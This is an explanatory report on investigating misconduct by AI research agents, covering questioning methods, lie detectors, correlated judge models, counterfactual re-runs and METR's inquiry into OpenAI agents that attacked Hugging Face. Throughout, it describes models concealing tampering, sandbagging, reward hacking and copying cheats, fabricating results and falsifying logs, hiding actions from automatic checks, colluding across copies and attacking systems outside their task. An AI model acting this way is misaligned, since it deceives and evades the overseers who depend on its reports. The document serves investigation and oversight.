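In the same study, the trained model revealed most when the questioner first asked it to choose between two statements, such as having or not having a secret goal, and then moved to more open questions. Starting with "What is your secret objective?" produced more denials. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about honesty or compliance, partly because some of the secret goals were not obviously harmful. An investigator can reasonably ask about the same event in several ways, but should record every version and every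 answer, because reporting only the wording that produced an admission would be cherry-picking.

Leading an agent toward an answer can produce one that is detailed but false. Li and colleagues began Claude Sonnet 4's reply with a partial sentence about its secret objective and let the model finish it. The model then revealed all the details of its real goal. But when its instructions also included an innocent cover story, it repeated that story in 97–100% of trials, often with invented details.

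An investigator can check whether an agent is simply agreeing by asking about a fault that is known not to have occurred. Suppose the investigator suspects that the agent deleted a failed run, and nine of ten copies of the agent admit it. If eight of the ten also admit deleting a dataset that is still on the disk, the admissions are very little evidence. If all ten deny deleting the dataset, the admissions about the run deserve more attention. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used control questions of this kind to test lie detectors, but did not test whether such questions improve an interview.

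Cooney and colleagues' results also suggest that no current tool can decide whether an agent's answer is a lie. They compared four detectors, three of which used the model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. These three had a median accuracy of 81–85% on models told to lie, where 50% is chance, but only 50–65% on models trained to conceal a behaviour. The fourth detector, a judge that read the chain of thought, still reached 82%, partly because they had selected models whose reasoning revealed the truth. For one detector, they also tried asking "did you lie?", "were you being honest?" and "was the answer truthful?". The wording made little difference, though they measured the model's internal activity and not its answers to these questions.

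### Sub-agents and shared instructions

A research agent often delegates parts of a task to sub-agents, which work in separate sessions and return their results. Each sub-agent sees only the text the main agent gave it and what it finds while working. The main agent may have seen only the sub-agent's summary. If a table is false, the investigator can compare what the sub-agent found, what it sent back and what the main agent wrote. These records are better evidence than later questioning, because the sub-agent's session has usually ended by then and only a new copy of the model can answer.

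It makes sense to read the instructions all the agents received before blaming any one of them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule, compared with 33% of agents in the first round of teamwork. The difference came largely from one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) broke the rule. An investigator who questioned only the agents might have concluded that teammates had influenced one another, although in the first round they had no teammates' work to copy.

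Agents can also pick up misconduct from one another. Hu and colleagues gave agents code from a teammate that had learned to cheat on its tests. With ten examples from other tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 used the same kind of cheat in about 85% of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Honest coding agents also wrote cheating code when they were given plans that involved cheating. In some chains of agents working on hard tasks, the cheating continued after the agent that started it had left, and in one model's chains the justifications in the code became more frequent and more persuasive.

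The agent that wrote the final code may therefore have copied both the fault and the excuse for it. Its explanation can be accurate about what it did and still not help the investigator find where the practice began, so the investigator has to trace the shared files back to the earliest version that contains the fault.

### Reviewers and the value of agreement

A reviewer model can provide useful evidence if the investigator knows what it received. If it had only the manuscript, its approval is not evidence about the underlying files. Even a reviewer that had the code can wrongly approve or reject a submission. Hu and colleagues found that reviewers reduced the number of cheating submissions that got through but sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

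Reviewers also tend to share the errors of the models they review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The overestimate was especially large for models from the same provider or family as the judge. Using another company's model may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Better models may not help either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more alike as their capabilities increased.

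A simple formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, their agreement is worth about as much as this number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an analysis in which Kohli applied this kind of correction to nine leading models from seven families and found only about two effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth about 2.2 votes, so adding more judges achieves almost nothing. These numbers come from judging tasks and may differ for accounts of an experiment.

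Copies of a single model are the least independent witnesses. If five copies read the same ambiguous log and all conclude that the run succeeded, the committee has learned how that model reads the log, but it doesn't have five independent accounts of the run. Disagreement is more informative, because the committee can look at the passage the copies read differently. Agreement is stronger evidence when the agents worked from separate records, for example when one read the training log and another recalculated the score from the saved predictions.

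### The human operator

The person who ran the agent is often the most important witness. Unlike the agent, this person remembers things that no log contains, such as a conversation about which result the funder hoped for. They may also be the respondent, so the usual interview rules apply.

A committee should ask the operator what they told the agent to do, which outputs they opened, whether they deleted or restarted any runs, and what they did when something looked wrong. It should also ask whether the operator had known the agent to invent results before, since this bears on recklessness. Like other human witnesses, the operator should answer before seeing the transcript. The committee can then compare the answers with the prompts, login records and file access times.

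Operators may sincerely confirm a false result because they learned about it from the agent. An operator who says that the experiment finished on Thursday may have watched the training curve, or may have read "experiment completed successfully" in the agent's summary. In the second case, the operator and the agent are a single source, so the committee still needs the log.

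## Re-running an agent to test its explanation

If the model, transcript and files still exist, an investigator can closely recreate the situation a research agent was in, change one feature of it, and run the same model again to see whether its behaviour changes. This is called a counterfactual re-run, and a committee cannot do it with a human scientist. The method does not depend on the agent answering truthfully, so it can test an explanation that questioning has left in doubt.

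### From rival explanations to an experiment

The investigator starts by listing explanations that predict different results. For the agent that reported 92% accuracy for a crashed experiment, the list might look like this.

| Possible explanation | What to change | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion: the agent mistook an old result for the new one | Remove the old results file | The agent stops reporting 92% |
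| Instruction-following: the prompt told it to fill in every cell of the table | Allow "run failed" as an entry | The agent reports the crash |
| A wish to score well: the prompt mentioned a reviewer who grades the paper | Remove the mention of the reviewer | The agent invents figures less often |

One run of each version proves little, because the same prompt can lead a model to different actions by chance. The investigator has to run each version many times and compare the rates. Choosing a yes/no question beforehand, such as "Does the paper give an accuracy for the crashed run?", helps prevent anyone from changing the criterion after seeing the results.

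A whole research project may take an agent many hours. Restarting from the transcript just before the disputed step, with the files as they stood then, takes less time and keeps the re-run closer to the original. But if the cause lies earlier, for example in how the agent planned the project, the investigator has to restart from before that point.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent trained a classifier on a quarter of the data, and its paper implied that it had used all of it. When questioned, the agent says it used a subset to save time. The investigator runs the project 100 times with a tight time limit, like the original, and 100 times with a generous limit. All the numbers in this example are invented.

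If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates and *n* is the number of runs in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n*)

The table shows four results the investigator might get.

| Used a subset, tight limit | Used a subset, generous limit | Difference in percentage points | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 44 ± 12 | Time pressure makes the agent use subsets, though something else must account for the remaining 18 |
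| 60 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 2 ± 14 | The agent's explanation is doubtful, because the limit has a modest effect at most |
| 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 1 ± 4 | Very little, because the re-runs may lack whatever led to the subset in the original run |
| 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | −40 ± 12 | The longer limit had another effect, perhaps by leading the agent to plan more experiments |

Ten runs per group would not be enough. The agent might use a subset in six of ten runs with the tight limit and two of ten with the generous one. If the limit made no difference and eight of the 20 runs used a subset, a gap at least that wide would still turn up about one time in six.

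Even the first result would not clear the agent, because time pressure can explain why it used a subset but not why it left this out of the paper. Disclosing a subset takes one sentence. The investigator should therefore count undisclosed subsets separately. If the agent used a subset for 62 papers and didn't disclose it in 50 of them, the next experiment should vary the instructions for writing the paper, not the time limit.

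The agent may also have used the subset to get a better score. To test this, the investigator can keep the tight time limit and change the data so that the subset scores worse than the full set. If the agent then uses the subset much less often, time was not its only reason.

### Why DeepSeek R1 hid tampering by an earlier copy of itself

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in a post on the Alignment Forum, used re-runs to find out why models had done suspicious things. They call this model forensics. They read the chain of thought to form hypotheses, edited the prompt or the environment to test them, and looked for independent evidence that supported the same explanation. They usually had no way to learn the true cause directly, so agreement between different methods was the best substitute.

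They studied four situations. The table gives one edit from each.

| Situation | What the model did | What the researchers changed | Rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maths test that an earlier copy of the model had supposedly made too easy | DeepSeek R1 denied seeing anything suspicious | An employee had tampered with the test instead | 46.9% to 7.4% |
| A maths test with a penalty for scoring above 50% | DeepSeek R1 gave wrong answers on purpose | Clearer signs that the user did not want a low score | 60.5% to 4.2% |
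| A funding email for a company whose main client spied on an ethnic minority | Kimi K2.5 told the investors | Less ethically troubling content | 65% to 35% |
| A guessing game with unreliable hints | Kimi K2 Thinking read the answer from a file | A casual game instead of a serious assessment | 76.8% to 56.5% |

In the case of the tampered test, R1 found a note that the researchers had written to look like it came from an earlier copy of R1. According to the note, the copy had replaced the questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. On a later form, R1 often answered no when asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious.

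To check whether R1 had understood that the form covered the note, the researchers changed the note so that the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then concealed it in only one of 86 runs, so it evidently understood the question.

R1's reasoning suggested another explanation, because in several runs it wrote that it was the same model as the note's author and should therefore act consistently with it. R1's rate of deception fell more than sixfold when the culprit was an employee, while the other models' rates at most halved. If concern about weapons had been the main cause, who tampered with the test should not have mattered much. R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), so greater trust in its own copy does not seem to explain the difference.

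The researchers then repeatedly regenerated R1's reasoning to remove sentences about the earlier copy. Deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. The rate also dropped when they deleted the note's line "I hope you understand why I did this". A desire for consistency therefore played a part, as did the reason for the tampering and the wording of the note.

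Research agents often read notes from their own earlier sessions. If one session drops a failed run and records this in the notes, a later session might repeat the omission for the same reason R1 did. The study did not test this, but an investigator could do so by attributing the note to a colleague and checking whether later sessions repeat the omission as often.

### Edits that mislead the investigator

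An edit does not always change what the investigator meant to change. In the maths test with a penalty, R1's reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to fail. Singh and colleagues first added a sentence saying the goal was to measure the model's maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. An investigator who stopped there might have concluded that R1 was protecting itself, but its reasoning had considered the added sentence and discounted it. Edits that removed the confusing features worked much better.

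The same edits reduced deliberate underperformance by OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero. The researchers were less confident about o3's motive because they could not read its full reasoning. Others dispute that confusion explains all of its behaviour. An edit that stops a behaviour may have removed the temptation as well as the confusion.

The casual version of the guessing game made Kimi K2 Thinking cheat less, but it also made the model reason more often that the task was a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The drop of about 20 points in cheating may therefore understate how much the serious assessment mattered.

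One cause can also mask the effect of another. Changing the client's country in the funding email from Myanmar to Sweden reduced Kimi K2.5's disclosure rate only from 65% to 59%, which could have been chance. After the researchers removed several other reasons to disclose, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. An investigator who changes one feature and finds no effect may therefore be wrong to rule it out, so it is worth repeating the test after removing the strongest cause.

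Removing the ethical content had the largest effect of any single change, but when Kimi K2.5 had to justify its edits to the email, it cited investor protection in every disclosure and ethics in 84%. When the researchers made it rank its motives instead, it put human rights first. Requiring a ranking may therefore be more useful than asking an open question, though this evidence comes from one model in one situation.

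An agent's apparent misconduct is sometimes carelessness. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes a test in which models had to review transcripts for cheating and decide whether to halt another model's release. Many let the release continue, often without reading all the transcripts, and this looked like a failure to report misconduct. An investigator should check what the agent opened before designing experiments about its motives.

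### Automating the investigation with CHIVE

Each of these cases took researchers a good deal of work. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the process with a system called CHIVE, developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator model reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question to detect it. This question stays fixed from then on.
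3. The investigator model runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how the rate changed.
4. A separate judge assesses whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

Google's Gemma-3-27B was given a short function that generates random numbers and wrongly answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. It actually returns values from 2 to 11. The code named the two inputs "max" and "min", although the first did not set the maximum. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the mistake from 26 of 30 answers to one of 30, which shows that the original names had caused it.

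An investigation of this kind cost about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the model under study. Re-running a research agent would cost far more, because a research project can involve thousands of steps, while CHIVE's answers were short.

The 30 answers are enough to detect large effects. When the rate is near 50%, the difference between two groups of 30 has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. When building their test questions, Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 or less. An investigator would need about 190 runs in each group to reduce the margin to 10 points.

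Rare behaviour is even harder to test by re-running the agent. CHIVE considers only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of answers. If an agent fabricates a result once in 200 runs, there is an 86% chance that 30 re-runs would contain no fabrication.

### Predicting the result without running it

A committee might not need re-runs if reading a transcript or a model's internal activity could reveal the cause of a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by giving another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asking how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some conditions Opus could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

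The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive for now. They note that most of the behaviours in their test were simple, and that the tools might do better on behaviours such as a deliberate attempt to fool a grader. Still, a committee should not accept a reading of a model's internal activity as proof of why the model changed a table if the committee can run the experiment instead.

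The team also trained models to predict their own behaviour. After each transcript, the model answered yes or no to questions such as "If the parameters were renamed, would your description change?" The correct answers came from the measured results. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B both improved substantially. They also got better at judging whether a hint had influenced their answers, although the training had not included hints.

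The larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, investigated itself, so the training could not have merely passed on the insight of a stronger investigator. A company would be in a similar position with its most capable model, since it would have no stronger model to investigate it. The training answers came from measured changes in the model's behaviour rather than its own opinion, but it could still overlook a cause by never testing it.

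Even after training, the models did not clearly predict their own behaviour better than Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour about as well as the other model predicted its own, so there was no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. Earlier studies with hints had disagreed on this point.

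Training models to explain their behaviour freely worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at attributing an answer to a hint rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's did not improve. On other behaviours, the explanations helped weak models predict the results of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were often specific, confident and wrong. An investigator looking for hypotheses therefore has no particular reason to ask the agent that did the work rather than another capable model.

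### What a re-run cannot replay

Repeated re-runs show what an agent tends to do in a given situation. If an agent invents a figure in 70% of re-runs with the reviewer's grade in the prompt and in 5% without it, the grade probably contributed to the original invention. But the agent might have invented the original figure even without the grade. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an earlier analysis of an autonomous agent treated this randomness between runs as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what happened.

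Small differences early in a run can greatly change what the agent does later. When Singh and colleagues restarted Kimi K2 Thinking from two different opening paragraphs in the guessing game, it cheated in 65.3% of runs with one and 37.7% with the other. An investigator who has the original reasoning should restart the agent with that reasoning intact up to the point under study, because a set of runs started from scratch will mix very different kinds of run.

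An agent's good conduct can also be a matter of chance. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had attacked real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the transcript, it usually carried on. Anyone who read only the original transcript would have thought the model more cautious than it was.

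The model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of the funding email runs, and its behaviour was nearly the same whether or not it did. That is reassuring for this case, but a model can suspect a test without writing so. The problem was harder when Anthropic rebuilt one incident as a simulation. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems.

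An investigator should therefore match the original run as closely as possible, including dates, file names and the state of the folders. Outside services are harder to reproduce, because a website the agent consulted in March may have changed by September. The investigator can replay saved responses, but these only cover requests the agent made in the original run.

If the provider has retired the model, its successor is a poor substitute. In the funding email test, Kimi K2.5 often disclosed the surveillance while DeepSeek v3.2 never did. A committee that can test only a different model should not attribute the result to the agent under investigation.

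### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A re-run can test a behavioural counterpart of each state of mind in the HHS rule: aim, awareness and indifference to a known risk. To look for an aim, the investigator changes whether the act would achieve it, as with the subset that no longer improves the score. To look for awareness, the investigator changes what the agent has been told. To look for indifference, the investigator makes the warning clearer and checks whether the agent takes more care.

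Anthropic's assessment shows that such tests can overturn an initial explanation. The company first reported that its models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had re-run Claude Mythos 5 with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked far less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

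Anthropic called Mythos 5's behaviour reckless, meaning the model was willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The legal concept of recklessness is stricter and requires a known risk of research misconduct.

Awareness can remain uncertain even after many experiments. *Model Incrimination*, a paper that extends the model forensics work to six situations, concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends towards less effort. The researchers found no good evidence that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, but flaws in their tests could have hidden such a belief, so they left the question open.

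Arguably, these terms should not be applied to models at all. They assume a single mind that holds a belief and acts on it, whereas one part of a model may register that an act is wrong while another part produces the act. A model's judgment of an act can also depend on who is supposed to have done it. After Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in the guessing game, it called its method legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when asked about someone else doing the same thing. A person who answered this way would seem to be making excuses, but it is unclear which answer, if either, reflects what the model "knew" while it was cheating.

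Words such as "aim" and "aware" are arguably useful if they help predict what a model will do in new situations. R1's "wish to be consistent" was useful because it predicted the effect of changing the culprit. But a committee can verify only the prediction, so its report should state that the agent omitted failed runs in 58 of 100 trials, and in 55 of 100 when the instructions warned against it. The report should not add that the agent was indifferent to the truth.

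Re-runs are of limited use in judging the person who used the agent. If the agent invents results in 40% of trials, someone who used it every day for a year had many chances to notice. But a re-run done after the accusation cannot establish what that person knew when submitting the paper.

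## An outside inquiry into AI agents at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents taking a computer-security test at OpenAI found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also describes their methods and mistakes in detail.

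The agents were not doing research, and there was no paper to compare with the records. But many had an impossible task and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, which is close to inventing a result for a failed experiment. They also left the same kinds of records as a research agent, so an inquiry into research agents could use METR's methods for collecting transcripts, checking that none were missing and reading them. METR's counts of how many agents misbehaved can't be applied to research agents, because the agents in the test were told to attack software, and the test's authors estimate that 30–40% of the targets had no permitted solution.

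### Seven questions and a fixed period

METR and OpenAI agreed on the inquiry's scope on 29 July. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. According to the company, 26 June was when a model first gained administrator access to the system that later carried the agents' messages, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Within that period, METR could answer seven questions.

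| Question | METR's answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they in use or only under test? | An unreleased research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public (about 5%) |
| What instructions did the agents have? | Nearly all, and perhaps all, had a task from the security test, which allowed only one way of attacking each target |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the main message board on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 July; many runs ended on 12 July |
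| What was their reasoning? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined in to help the group cheat |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Often from automatic checks, rarely from people |
| Did copies of the models collaborate? | Yes, in projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

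OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six resemble ones that METR had proposed for such inquiries. METR could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were also out of scope. A misconduct committee could not accept all these limits, because it has to follow up signs of further misconduct.

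### Three visits, with more data each time

METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company's staff to extract the data, whereas an institution investigating misconduct sequesters the records itself.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought. They asked for more and received about 200 during the first visit, along with a full copy of the main message board. The copy had 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which METR pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The copy arrived late on the last day, and METR wrote in its first draft that the team could not draw confident conclusions.

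OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way help to reconstruct an attack, but they can't show how common a behaviour was, and they may leave out agents that took part without using the search terms. On 3 August METR proposed collecting a broader set. It offered to go ahead without the broader set if its report could state what was missing, and OpenAI chose that option because gathering the additional data would take substantially longer.

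During the second visit, METR measured the gap by drawing 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 attack messages and traced 25% of them. On 12 August, OpenAI sent METR its analysis and invited the team back to examine a more complete set.

The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for any mention of the main message board between 7 and 13 July. This brought METR's total to about 1,300. The additional context helped the investigators correct some misreadings. For example, they had taken one recurring word for the name of a project phase, but it was an agent's name.

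METR also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, asking how the company had assembled the datasets and how they interpreted the agents' behaviour. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This training might explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers on the message board, and an investigator might not learn about it from the transcripts.

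### Tracing 100 messages back to their authors

For the final check, METR drew another 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that posted each message. It found the exact action for 93. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action, usually because the transcript ended early or had a gap. It could not identify the author of the remaining message.

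If 5% of all messages had come from authors missing from the transcripts, a random sample of 100 would include at most one such message only about 4% of the time. METR's estimate that its agents wrote "well over 95%" of the messages is therefore reasonable, though a sample of 100 cannot establish the figure precisely. Because many transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that it could see only a little over 90% of the board's activity.

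This check starts from the message board, so it cannot detect messages that agents exchanged elsewhere or deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR searched the transcripts separately for both. It found some communication on other channels, probably a small minority of the total. It also found that agents had tried to delete messages, but none of the attempts appeared to succeed.

An investigator can use the same method on a research agent by picking 100 files at random from the project's storage and looking for the session that created each one. If 20 files have no matching session, the laboratory may not have handed over all the transcripts, or a program may have run without being logged.

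### What was missing from the records

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from points where an agent saw the time, for example in the output of a command. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, this method would date step 120 to 10:10, assuming that every step took equally long.

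METR tested the estimated times by hiding known times and predicting each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is little guide to accuracy in long stretches without any. Within one transcript, the order of the steps is enough to show what an agent had received before it wrote something, but an investigator needs the times to compare several agents, for instance to find out which first posted a false figure.

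When a reset restored an agent's container to an earlier state, the most recent steps were lost from both the transcript and the agent's memory. METR estimates that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. One agent later came across its own messages and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Questioning that agent about the lost period would have been useless, but the messages were still on the board.

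About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, apparently only as small tests, though METR could not rule out subtler cases. Tamper-evident logs help reveal later changes, but an investigator should also compare the most important entries with a record the agents could not access.

The largest gap in the inquiry was that METR could not question or re-run the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could report the reasons the agents wrote down but could not test them. A re-run might have shown, for example, whether agents would still have joined the attack if the requests had seemed to come from an outsider instead of a fellow agent. Restricting access to a model that has attacked another company is a sensible precaution, but its developer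 could still run it for investigators in a closed environment.

### AI analysts and their mistakes

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes). Three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the model, worth about $400,000.

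METR ran twelve searches, each for one kind of behaviour. The model went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent summarised the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. A search for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten hits, but three to six were genuine, and none of those agents had alerted one.

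The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and METR did not have time to read it all closely. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR's first search for deception missed all the falsified entries.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, which METR had review the case, suggested that the first had perhaps overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but anyone who read only their summaries would have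 underestimated what the agent did.

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that its analysts had lied or deliberately misled it, and it worried that reading about agents colluding might have made them more inclined to collude. HHS bars investigators with conflicts of interest, and the same logic should keep a model from analysing its own case. Another company's model would avoid the most obvious conflict but could still make the same errors as the first. People should therefore also read random sections of the transcripts before they see any summaries, and count what the analysts missed.

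METR says in its defence that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. It accepts that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times in its private report to the company. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

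In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit, allowing data from only one week and limiting other access. The agreed period was 18 days, but virtually all the transcripts came from the last week, so the complaint about the data is largely justified. Blumenthal also asked whether METR had received data about an abandoned German website, where other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He called for mandatory independent audits.

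METR also depends on companies' goodwill for future access. Its investigators acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stand by their claims and conclusions. They also point out that OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, answered their questions openly and twice invited them back.

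OpenAI's reasons for the dates are plausible for a study limited to the attack on Hugging Face. Its argument that a fuller dataset would take too long is weaker, since OpenAI supplied a nearly complete one twelve days after METR first proposed it. METR's account of that week is well supported, but OpenAI decided which week and which questions METR could examine.

### The access METR had asked for

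On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of what outside investigators need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, and the table compares it with what METR received.

| What METR asked for | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
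| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Ability to search the training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, plus time for writing and revision |

For an even deeper inquiry, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It also accepts that a narrower first investigation can establish basic facts sooner, and its work at OpenAI fits that description.

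In September Anthropic agreed to broader terms for a METR inquiry into its models' attacks on outside systems. There had been four incidents by then. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR had not published a report on this inquiry by early December 2026.

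Anthropic had used an AI-assisted search to find incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, in preparation for the inquiry, it found a set that this search had missed, one of which contained the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. An institution should not assume that a laboratory's first search of its own logs is complete.

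Broad access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In a report separate from the incident inquiry, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers cannot check those conclusions against the redacted evidence. A university or journal that commissions an inquiry into a company's research agent should negotiate access to an unredacted version for its own reviewers.

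### Whether staff can speak freely

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

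OpenAI and the dismissed researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though he considered that communication part of his job. Balesni believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini reports that, according to Wang, OpenAI said the reason was access to an executive's email, but the company had granted that access for recruiting and had not acted on a request to remove it.

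OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR. It has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The three wrote in a joint letter that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

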